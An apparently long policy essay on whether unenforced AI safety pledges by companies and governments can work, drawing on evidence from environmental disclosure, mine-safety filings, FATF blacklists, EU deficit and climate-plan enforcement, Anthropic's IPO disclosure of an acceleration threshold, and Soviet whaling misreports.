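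Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, want AI regulation to follow this model. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, and that regulators know less about it than the companies do. They would instead require each company to manage its own risks under continuous human oversight. They compare this to a leash, which protects passers-by only if someone holds it firmly. A regulator can check whether a factory or an AI company is managing its risks, but under a pledge treaty the government would oversee itself, and often its national developers as well.

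*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) helps clarify when outside checks matter. It followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and covered a wider group of state programmes. These offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, or charged filing fees and penalised plants for not reporting. None legally required a plant to pollute less, yet they reduced average releases by 11 to 15 percent.

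Bui and Kapon included only plants that reported in all 16 years, so plants leaving the register could not have caused the decline. They also found that useful information spread between plants in the same industry, even across state lines. If information from planning spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison plants would have learned from the plants with plans, and the 30 percent estimate would be too low.

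The filing fees and reporting penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. For other chemicals, a plant had less reason to fear that anyone would notice a wrong figure. Better monitoring does not necessarily lower reported pollution. According to an earlier Brandeis University paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, the reported figure can rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify it. In a treaty, a penalty for filing late or not at all would therefore do little to make claims about secret AI tests more accurate.

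### Mine-safety records in front of investors

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, with a clause requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up the same records on a government website.

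In a 2017 study of the rule, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines with SEC-registered owners to other mines, before and after the change. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* gives the main results from a working-paper version, which covered 151 registered owners. Their mines received about 11 percent fewer safety citations per inspection hour than the comparison mines and had 13 percent fewer injuries. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines really were operating more carefully.

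The records were already public, so the new rule disclosed only information that people could already find. Its effect must have come from where the information appeared and who had to deal with it there. The comparison also removes the effects of anything that changed for all mines, including stricter federal inspection after the disaster. Counting citations per inspection hour accounts for the possibility that inspectors visited some mines more often.

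But Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, so other listed owners may have felt more pressure than private ones for reasons unrelated to the filings. The study also cannot completely separate the effect of investors from that of executives. A chief executive who has to certify a financial report may read the safety record in it for the first time and demand changes before any shareholder reacts.

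There is some direct evidence that investors noticed. In an early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, a company's value fell by 0.39 percent on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to get miners out of a dangerous area at once. That is $19.5 million for a company worth $5 billion, while the mine-safety agency's largest fine for a single violation at the time was about $220,000. As with SB 53, the formal penalty was small compared with what else the company could lose.

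Congress and a federal agency had set the safety standard for mines, and inspectors had decided that the mine failed it, so investors did not have to judge its safety themselves. An investor who reads an AI company's framework has to judge whether the promises are good and whether the company has kept them, usually without access to the tests.

### Carbon figures in British annual reports

Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports in 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the companies then cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to a control group of other European firms. The cuts did not noticeably reduce the companies' gross margins.

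The study used emissions that installations had to report under the European Union's carbon trading system, where independent verifiers check the numbers, so a company could not have produced the 8 percent difference by changing how it counted emissions for its annual report. Firms in the control group faced the same European carbon price, so a change in that price cannot explain the difference. Any such comparison must treat power stations separately, because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity generation in the same year.

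*The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a second study, by Jouvenot and Krueger, that also found lower emissions after a disclosure mandate. Neither result shows that investors caused the reductions. Managers may have been embarrassed by how their figures compared with a rival's, or may have discovered how much fuel they were wasting, as managers at the factories Bennear studied seem to have done.

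The British rule required companies to report a number that readers could compare across companies and years, though it set no target and gave no grades. Outsiders may need at least such a number, and a company's or country's promise to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable" does not provide one.

### Anthropic tells investors about a threshold

Until 2026, investors had few chances to react to a frontier developer's safety claims in a public market. Anthropic's share sale was one. Selling shares to the public makes false statements much riskier, for the legal reasons already described. It also requires a company to report regularly to investors and to file changes to its prospectus publicly, so anyone can compare the drafts.

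*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) made such a comparison. In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it wrote that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

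The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One way to meet it is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI doing research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The company worries that AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to understand and control it.

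Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public therefore learned of it from a document written for investors, although SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months. This is modest support for securities law as a source of information. Anthropic might have announced it elsewhere soon after, since it had said the day before that it would publish more about acceleration.

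Outsiders still couldn't check the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen an unredacted version of the company's August risk report, and calculated from the report's figures that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold of 2 in July. If specialists with inside access can disagree about whether the factor is above 2, a fund manager is unlikely to be able to settle it.

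A company also has reason to warn about every risk in its prospectus, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to sue if the risk comes true. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the phrase "existential risk to humanity". According to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A warning does not oblige the company to reduce the risk, and the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of filings.

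The disclosure does not seem to have deterred investors. On 17 November, a week after it, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. The offer price must therefore have been about $83, above the range given two days or so earlier.

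This is one company with no earlier market price to compare, so nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the disclosure. A fall of 0.39 percent, like the one after an imminent danger order, would be too small to detect beside a first-day rise of 17 percent. There is also good reason to expect no fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan centred on using AI to speed up AI research, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, news that progress is about to double would be excellent for sales even though it is alarming for safety.

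A mine owner loses money when miners have to leave the mine, so the interests of investors and miners partly coincide. Investors in an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe but would share fully in the profits from moving faster. The mining result is good reason to expect investors to punish a lapse that could close down a product or bring lawsuits, but it is poor evidence that they would punish a company for crossing a dangerous capability threshold.

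Shareholders who objected would have limited power. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its public mission alongside shareholders' financial interests. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Other shareholders can sell their shares but can hardly take over the company. These limits also protect the company from shareholders who want less safety, so they are not obviously a weakness.

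Meeting the threshold now triggers less than it might have under older versions of the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that those versions tied capability levels to safeguards the company had to have in place, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if necessary. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development more closely, do more security research and systematically test its models' alignment. It separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

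### Banks and the Financial Action Task Force

Governments do not issue shares, but they and their banks depend on lenders. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, uses this dependence to fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It sets detailed standards, sends experts from other countries to evaluate each government, and publishes lists of governments with serious failings, but it cannot fine anyone.

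Julia Morse, a political scientist, studied these lists in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and the later book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted governments criminalized terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted. Listed governments acted faster, and the effect was stronger in countries with closer ties to international finance.

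Morse argues that banks do much of the enforcing. A bank that deals with a listed country has to make more checks and runs a greater risk of trouble with its own regulator, so it charges more, delays payments or stops doing business there. Local banks and companies then complain to their government. In February 2012 the FATF moved Thailand to a harsher list. Thai banks worried about their foreign business, and parliament passed the missing laws about a year later. Thailand was off the lists by mid-2013.

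The FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so listed governments have more to fix than others. That could make the list look more effective than it is. It is harder to explain this way why financially connected countries respond more strongly, and that pattern supports Morse's account of the banks.

Studies disagree about how a listing affects international flows of money. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 percent of a country's GDP on average. Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no significant average effect on cross-border bank flows from the earlier lists. The threat of a listing may still work if governments and their banks expect it to hurt them, but the size of the actual harm is uncertain.

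Bankers in London or New York could check a list instead of reading Thai law. They were also reacting partly to their own regulators, who expected more caution with listed countries, so state power contributed a good deal to this "market pressure".

### Report cards for governments

In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied a grade with less money at stake. Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that sorts countries into tiers by how well they combat human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons found that governments were quicker to make trafficking a crime after the report began to cover them, and even quicker after a harsh grade.

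A country in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, but presidents often waive the penalty. Kelley and Simmons therefore attribute much of the effect to reputation, and to the activists, journalists and officials who can use a bad grade at home. Governments that drew the State Department's attention may have had worse trafficking problems and been closer to acting anyway. Governments can also easily improve a grade by passing a law, which does not by itself free trafficking victims.

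With Rush Doshi, they later studied the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. *The Power of Ranking* (2019) found that governments changed rules the index measured, and that the ranking influenced professional investors' views of a country. India's government publicly set a goal of reaching the top 50.

Such a powerful number gives governments a reason to pressure whoever produces it. In 2021 outside investigators found that World Bank staff had altered data under pressure from the bank's leadership, raising China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition of the index. The bank then abandoned the index. The trafficking grades had a similar problem. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's trafficking experts on 14 countries, including China and India. The United States began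 grading itself in 2010 and gave itself the top grade.

### Whether self-set pledges give lenders anything to act on

Outside pressure was strongest where someone other than the government or company set the standard, where the result was simple enough for a non-specialist to use, and where investors or lenders had a reason to respond.

| Document or list | Who sets the standard | What outsiders see | Who can respond |
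|---|---|---|---|
| US mine-safety records | Congress and a federal agency | Citations and danger orders | Shareholders |
| FATF lists | The FATF | Listed or not | Banks and their regulators |
| US trafficking report | The United States | A tier | Aid officials, activists, other governments |
| Paris climate pledges | Mostly each government | A target, often hard to compare | Other governments, voters, some lenders |
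| AI company frameworks | Mostly each company | Text, usually without firm triggers | Prosecutors, customers, investors |

A self-set pledge usually fails the first test because each state chooses its own standard, though outsiders can add a common one afterwards. For example, Climate Action Tracker rates countries' climate policies, with "critically insufficient" as the lowest rating, but banks have no duty to treat a country with that rating more cautiously.

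A few governments have tied the interest on some of their debt to their climate pledges. In October 2022 Uruguay sold $1.5 billion of bonds with an interest rate that depends on two targets from its pledge, one for the intensity of its greenhouse gas emissions and the other for its native forests. The rate rises by 0.15 percentage points for each target Uruguay misses and falls by the same amount for each one it beats by a set margin. Missing both would add about $4.5 million a year in interest.

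That is a small sum even for Uruguay, and the government volunteered for it. Still, the bond shows that a self-set pledge can have financial consequences if it contains numbers that others can verify. A similar AI bond would need an equally verifiable measure. A pledge such as "We test every frontier model before our agencies use it" would not work, because lenders would have no way to discover a missed test.

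Lenders would also need a reason to care about a state's AI safeguards. Bond investors want to be repaid, and a government that quietly relaxes its safeguards may raise expectations of growth and tax revenue. The Anthropic sale is slight evidence of this problem for companies, and the problem could carry over to states more easily than the encouraging results from mining and banking.

### Large powers

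The FATF has listed some important economies. Türkiye was on its grey list, the milder of its two current lists, from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa was on it from 2023 to 2025. Russia was put on an earlier blacklist in 2000 and removed in 2002 after passing a law against money laundering, but at the time Russia was weak and wanted to join the FATF. In 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, but it repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

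The United States has never been on the lists, although its 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest possible rating for failing to make companies reveal their real owners. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

Even a listing would work differently against the United States or China. International banks need dollars and American customers, so few could avoid the United States. China's largest banks belong to the state, and the government controls much of the money that crosses its borders. Investors can put pressure on a large economy when they fear losing their own money. In September 2022, Britain's borrowing costs jumped within days of an unfunded tax-cutting budget. But that budget threatened the value of the government's bonds, which a false report about AI testing might never do.

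A bad AI grade would most hurt countries that buy advanced chips or computing services from abroad, because suppliers could refuse to sell to them. Most of these countries do not train the most capable models. The United States and China do, and they also control much of the supply that would have to be withheld for a bad grade to hurt them.

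## What happens when the regulated party is a government

American towns run power plants and waterworks under the same environmental laws as private owners, and the European Union can take its member states to court. Because these governments face an enforcer, their compliance records help show how much of the problem with unenforced pledges comes from the pledger being a government rather than from the lack of enforcement.

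### Public and private plants under the same law

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Their air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. Their water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. Of these utilities, 89 percent were public, mostly under local governments.

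A public hospital and a private one burn much the same fuel under the same limits, so comparing them isolates the effect of ownership fairly well. Konisky and Teodoro also adjusted for earlier violations, state, year, local poverty and income, and facility features such as size.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Rough absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules | 9% more likely | 1 more facility in 100 each year |
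| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | 1 more facility in 100 each year |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | 1 more per utility every 50 years |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | 1 more per utility every five or six years |
| Any punitive sanction for air violators | 1% less likely | Almost none |
| Fine for air violators | 20% less likely | 5 fewer in 100 |
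| Formal action against water violators | 3% less likely | 3 fewer in 100 |

Some of these percentages reflect small absolute changes. About 5 percent of facilities have a high-priority air violation in a given year, so one more violator per 100 facilities is a 20 percent increase.

Among the three gaps in punishment, only the one for fines is statistically significant. The 1 percent gap in sanctions is indistinguishable from zero because its margin of error is many times larger. For formal action against water utilities, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 18 percent of the time. Konisky and Teodoro still count this gap as evidence because their data cover nearly every large utility rather than a sample, but chance could have affected the results in the four years they studied.

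The evidence for the gaps in violations is stronger, though the two gaps for air pollution were no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large polluter. They attribute this to the greater variety of facilities. The adjustments may also miss some disadvantages of public ownership. For example, a public hospital that has to take patients whom others turn away may have less money for a new boiler.

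The gap in monitoring violations matters most for a pledge treaty, which depends on honest reports, but another study found the opposite gap. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, by Fu, Liu and Swallow, used more than two million violation records and found that public water systems broke health standards more often than private ones but had fewer monitoring and reporting violations. They suspect that some private owners skip a cheap test to avoid finding a problem that would be expensive to fix. Konisky and Teodoro had left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, many of which are private operations with few staff, such as mobile-home parks, so both results may be right for the systems they cover.

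Overall, public owners did only somewhat worse than private ones under the same rules and regulator. If public ownership made enforcement useless, the gaps should have been much wider.

### Why a town might risk a fine

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gaps through politics. One can write their argument as a comparison of costs. Let c be the direct cost of complying and s the extra political cost of finding the money. A violator receives a penalty f with probability p, overturns it on appeal with probability a, and loses m in business or investment. The owner complies when

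c + s < p(1 − a)f + m.

Konisky and Teodoro assume that c and f are the same for both kinds of owner. The other four terms all make a public body more likely to violate the rules. A mayor who raises water rates to pay for a new filter may lose the next election, so s is higher. Regulators often sympathise with other public servants, so p is lower. Public bodies have allies in the legislature, which raises a, and they have no shareholders to lose, which lowers m.

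Suppose the filter costs $1 million and the penalty is $3 million. A private owner with s = $0.1 million, p = 25 percent, a = 10 percent and m = $0.5 million would pay $1.1 million to comply and expect to lose about $1.2 million by violating, so it buys the filter. A town with s = $0.5 million, p = 20 percent, a = 30 percent and m = $0.1 million would face a cost of $1.5 million for complying and an expected loss of only about $0.5 million for violating, so it doesn't. Tripling the penalty would raise the town's expected loss to about $1.4 million, which is still less than the cost of complying. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a larger fine may be a poor remedy when the main obstacle is political.

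The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, lost a series of court decisions over the Tellico Dam, which violated the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam after a political appeal that few private firms could hope to win. A regulator also can't credibly threaten to close some public bodies. Teodoro and Konisky point out in *Environmental Regulation* (2015) that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

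This political explanation fits the results, but the study measured violations and penalties and did not test the explanation directly. Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that future research could include interviews with regulators and the people they regulate. Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring its own problems, such as less accountability. Better incentives and practical help for public agencies are other options.

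A government with an AI pledge could have a far higher s than a town. An official who wants to delay a new AI system to test its safety may have to persuade a president to risk falling behind a rival.

### Sewage works that responded to punishment

The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found a more encouraging result under a third American law, the Clean Water Act. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, from the KU Institute for Policy & Social Research, summarises their study, which used monthly records from 1997 to 2016 for 2,515 large facilities in six states. Of these, 728 were privately owned, 1,346 were municipal sewage works, and 441 were other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants.

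Earnhart and Jacobson found that government-owned facilities committed measurably fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but found no significant effect at private facilities. Municipal sewage works exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but were much better at reporting. Other public facilities exceeded their limits less often than private ones, even though they received less attention from regulators.

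These findings are compatible with Konisky and Teodoro's, because a facility can violate more often and still respond more strongly to punishment. For example, a public plant might cut its violations from ten a year to seven after an enforcement action, while a private plant commits five a year both before and after one.

Private managers may not respond to an actual penalty because they had already allowed for the risk of punishment and so learn little from it. A public manager may have wanted to repair the works for years without getting the money. An order from a regulator gives that manager an argument the council can't easily ignore. The order therefore imposes a penalty and also lowers s, the political cost of complying. The data aren't enough to confirm this, though Earnhart and Jacobson also suspect that institutional and non-financial motives matter.

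The studies also seem to disagree about how hard regulators are on public owners, but their findings can both be true if public facilities commit more violations. Konisky and Teodoro found that public violators were less likely to pay a fine than private ones, but they counted only facilities already in violation. Another study found that regulators took action against municipal sewage works more often than against private facilities. If a private plant commits 10 violations and regulators act on 25 percent of them, it faces two or three actions. A public plant with 20 violations faces four, even if regulators act on only 20 percent.

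Sewage works are also harder for public managers to keep in compliance than power plants. A factory can slow production when its treatment equipment fails, but a town can't have residents stop producing sewage after heavy rain, so some of the violations are beyond a manager's control.

If outside orders help public managers get money, an enforcer could be useful even against a government that fines don't deter. A ministry's safety official who has failed to get a budget for testing AI models could point to a formal finding that the country is breaking its own pledge. This would work only if the official's superiors cared about the finding.

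### The fines that came to zero

An American town has no vote on whether the Environmental Protection Agency fines it, but national governments in the European Union have some control over the body that enforces EU rules against them. The EU's rules on public borrowing show how much that control can matter.

An EU member state should keep its yearly budget deficit below 3 percent of GDP. If it doesn't, the Council, where the governments' finance ministers meet, sets a deadline for correcting the deficit. Since 2011, a euro-area country that takes no effective action has risked a fine of up to 0.2 percent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the fine, and the ministers need a large majority to reject it. Governments adopted this voting rule during the debt crisis to make it harder to protect one another.

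*Excessive deficit procedure* (PubAffairs Bruxelles, 2016) describes how the Council repeatedly extended the deadlines for Spain and Portugal to correct their deficits. Portugal's deadline moved from 2013 to 2014 and then to 2015, and Spain's from 2012 to 2013, 2014 and then 2016. In 2015, Portugal's deficit was still 4.4 percent of GDP and Spain's was 5.1 percent, partly because Spain had relaxed its budget that year. On 12 July 2016, the Council found that neither country had taken effective action. Less than four weeks later, it set both fines at zero and gave Spain until 2018.

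Portugal's fine would have been about €359 million. The rules allow a reduction in exceptional economic circumstances, but the Council of the EU found none (*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350*, 2017). It also rejected Portugal's argument that paying would make the deficit harder to correct, because the sum was too small to have that effect. The Council cancelled the fine anyway, citing Portugal's earlier spending cuts and its promises of further cuts and reforms.

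The Brexit vote had taken place only weeks earlier. DW quoted the economics commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, as saying that "sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public". Konisky and Teodoro predicted this reluctance among regulators, but here it is much stronger. The public power plants they studied were 20 percent less likely than private ones to pay a fine, whereas no euro-area country has ever paid one for an excessive deficit.

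Leniency may not have done much harm in this case. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 percent of GDP in 2016 and Spain's fell below 3 percent in 2018, so both met their new deadlines. Economic recovery helped a great deal, and the threat of losing some EU funds remained for several months after the fines were dropped.

Spain did have to pay a fine of €18.9 million that the Council imposed in July 2015, but it was for misreporting. The region of Valencia had kept health spending out of its accounts for years. Austria paid a similar fine in 2018. The regulation lets the Commission inspect a government's accounts on site when it suspects that someone has misrepresented them.

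The false accounts were probably easier to punish than the missed targets. A government can blame a recession for a deficit, but not for leaving hospital bills out of its accounts. Negotiators of an AI treaty might therefore get more from a penalty for false reports than from one for broken pledges. Inspectors would also need access to the equivalent of the accounts, such as records of when a government tested a model and when it started using it.

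### Plans with an enforcer behind them

The EU's national energy and climate plans are the closest existing match to pledges that states set themselves and an outside body enforces. Each member state writes its own plan for the period up to 2030. The Commission comments on a draft, and the state must take the comments into account or publish its reasons for not doing so. The state then reports on its progress every two years. Some of the plan's targets come from other binding EU laws, but the state chooses its own contributions to the EU's shared goals for renewable energy and energy efficiency.

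States still submitted their plans late. The latest drafts were due in June 2023, but the European Commission's *National energy and climate plans* shows that only 21 of 27 arrived in time for the Commission's assessment that December. The final versions were due on 30 June 2024.

| Date | Final plans received, out of 27 | Commission's response to the missing plans |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 14 | Formal notices to 13 states |
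| March 2025 | 22 | Final warnings to five states |
| End of April 2025 | 24 | Public appeal to three states |
| October 2025 | 26 | Court case against Poland |
| 2026 | 27 | None needed |

The figures for November and March come from Agence Europe's *European Commission asks five Member States to present their updated Energy-Climate Plans* (2025). Ten months after the deadline, 89 percent of EU members had filed, whereas the latest Paris pledges took 21 months to reach about 86 percent. They are richer than most parties to the Paris Agreement and have larger ministries, so the enforcer is not the only reason EU members filed faster.

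Enforcement seems to make governments file eventually, but not on time. In 2026 the Commission opened cases against 19 states that had missed the deadline for draft building renovation plans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU begins legal steps against 20 countries over delayed energy reporting* (2026).

When the Commission took Poland to court, Notes from Poland's *EU launches legal action against Poland over lack of climate plan* (2025) reported that Poland was the last to file its energy and climate plan. According to Polskie Radio, Polish ministries publicly blamed one another for the delay, and the deputy climate minister said Poland could have avoided the case. The plan still needed approval from a newly created energy ministry. This looks like the political cost in Konisky and Teodoro's account, since finishing a document has little direct cost.

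The Polish government adopted the plan on 8 June 2026, according to KPMG's *National Energy and Climate Plan*, eight months after the Commission had decided to sue. By then the energy ministry had lowered its 2040 target for renewables' share of electricity from 79.8 to 68 percent, as Clean Energy Wire's *Dispatch from Poland* (2026) reported. It also planned more nuclear power, so the lower target does not necessarily mean higher emissions. But the court case could only make Poland produce a plan, not keep to a target it had chosen itself.

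### How the plans changed after review

EU states' final energy and climate plans were stronger than their drafts. The European Commission's *EU-wide assessment of the final updated national energy and climate plans* (2025) assessed them against the EU's goal of cutting emissions from sectors such as transport, buildings and farming by 40 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. The drafts fell more than 6 percentage points short, and the final plans about 2. The number of states expecting to meet their national targets through their own measures rose from 8 to 12.

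The plans improved less on energy efficiency. The drafts would have delivered a 5.8 percent improvement, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new recommendations* (2024), and the final plans 8.1 percent, against a goal of 11.7 percent. States had therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap on efficiency, where they choose their own contributions, compared with about two-thirds on emissions, where EU law sets each of them a binding target. The two goals differ in many other ways, so binding targets may not be the reason.

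It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the Commission's comments, because governments had another year to work on their plans and new EU climate laws were taking effect. A better plan does not guarantee lower emissions. The Commission found that most plans did not explain in enough detail how states would meet their targets for forests and other land.

Even so, the Commission can tell a government that its draft is too weak while there is still time to change it, a step the Paris Agreement lacks. An AI treaty could do something similar without a court, by letting experts comment on draft pledges and requiring governments to publish their replies.

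### Penalties from the EU's court

The Court of Justice has penalised member states more readily than the finance ministers have. In 2025 the Commission opened 552 cases against states for breaking EU law and referred 71 to the court, according to Eunews (2026). In 20 of the referrals it asked for financial penalties.

The European Commission usually has to win two court rulings before a state must pay for breaking the law. The first ruling establishes the breach. If the state still doesn't comply, the Commission can return to court and ask for a financial penalty. The Commission explains that the court may order a lump sum for the time the breach has already lasted and a daily payment until it ends. The Commission suggests an amount, but the judges decide.

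The European Commission calculates daily payments from a base of €3,560, according to the annex to its notice (European Commission, 2026). It multiplies this by factors for the seriousness of the breach, its duration and the country. Belgium's country factor is 0.93, so with a seriousness factor of 10 and a duration factor of 2, it would face about €66,000 a day, or €24 million a year. That is a small amount for a national budget, but the court has imposed much larger payments.

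The threat of a penalty sometimes works quickly. In 2017 Poland ignored a court order to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest. That November the court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day, and Poland withdrew its heavy machinery.

Poland was more stubborn over the Turów coal mine near the Czech border. It kept mining after the court ordered it to stop in 2021, and refused to pay the resulting penalty of €500,000 a day. The daily penalties ended after Poland settled with the Czech government in February 2022, and mining continued. The Commission deducted the accumulated €68.5 million from EU money owed to Poland, according to Agence Europe's *Turów mine*. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal* (2026) confirms that the settlement did not cancel the debt.

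In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to carry out a ruling on asylum seekers. Hungary did not pay. After seven months of daily penalties, it had still not told the Commission of any steps to comply, according to a Commission letter published on AsktheEU. By then the Commission had recovered €293 million plus interest, again by deducting it from EU funds.

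These cases probably make penalties look less effective than they are. Most disputes end before anyone asks for a fine, so the ones that reach that stage involve the governments least willing to comply. The cases still show that a court can take money from an unwilling government without changing its policy.

### What an enforcer would add to an AI treaty

An enforcer would probably get more governments to file their pledges, though many would still file late. It could also help officials who already want to comply, and punish false reports if inspectors had access to the evidence. The American studies suggest that public ownership alone does not prevent these effects. Governments become much harder to restrain when they share control of the enforcer, as they do under the deficit rules.

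A treaty with a court would not automatically have a way to collect penalties. The EU can deduct them from the large sums it sends its members every year, and it has no army or police force to collect them otherwise. The United States and China receive no comparable payments from any international body. A treaty could require members to pay a deposit, but the two governments would first have to agree to put their own money at risk.

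A heavy fine is also more likely to make a government leave an AI treaty than leave the EU, because leaving the EU means losing easy access to its market.

There is also less evidence about more powerful regulated parties. Records exist for thousands of American waterworks and a few dozen cases involving European states, but there is almost nothing on a nuclear power whose rivals are trying to enforce its promises. A state can withdraw from a treaty or refuse inspections on grounds of military secrecy, while an American town has no such way out of the Safe Drinking Water Act.

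## Cases of state secrecy, state ownership and uninspected self-reports

SB 53 lets a company keep parts of its published safety documents secret for national security reasons. European law exempts military and security uses of AI from its rules entirely. The state that regulates a company can therefore check the company's claim of secrecy, but there is mostly no such check on a government's claim.

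### Who judges a claim of secrecy

According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 lets a company redact a published document only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. The company must justify the redaction and keep the original, so California's attorney general could subpoena the original and compare the two. A company that cited national security to hide that it had skipped biological tests would be taking a serious risk.

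Sensitive information also reaches officials through incident reports. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California may pass these reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Someone outside the company can see the reports and the redacted passages, although the public cannot.

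The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The act doesn't require a defence contractor to write anything about such a system, so the contractor has nothing to redact. According to *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems are excluded because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state and public international law already governs military matters.

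The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the act still covers the civilian uses of a model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and that other laws may limit the exclusion. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments ordering telecoms companies to hand over data could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security.

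The Council of Europe's AI convention has wider gaps. It exempts national security work as well as defence, although the European Commission (2025) notes that security work must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and says it applies to any type of entity, so it can cover private firms working for a security agency. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the risks of using their own unreleased models.

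China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that an institution develops and uses without offering them to the public.

Legislators and judges can sometimes review what a government keeps secret. Committees of Congress can question American intelligence agencies in closed sessions, and some courts can read classified files. But these reviewers work for the same state, and its treaty partners take no part in the review.

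The contrast between companies and states also weakens when a company works for a government. A developer with classified federal contracts can't lawfully show the details of that work to California officials who lack clearance, so that part of its business is about as secret as the government it serves.

### Soviet whaling fleets

The Soviet government sent false treaty reports about the whaling industry it owned, and the case is unusually well documented. It had signed the 1946 international whaling convention, which required each member to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales it killed. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) used these reports to set catch limits.

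Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true Soviet whale catch from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and didn't report 178,726 of them, about a third. The totals by species show that the fleets lied about some species more than others.

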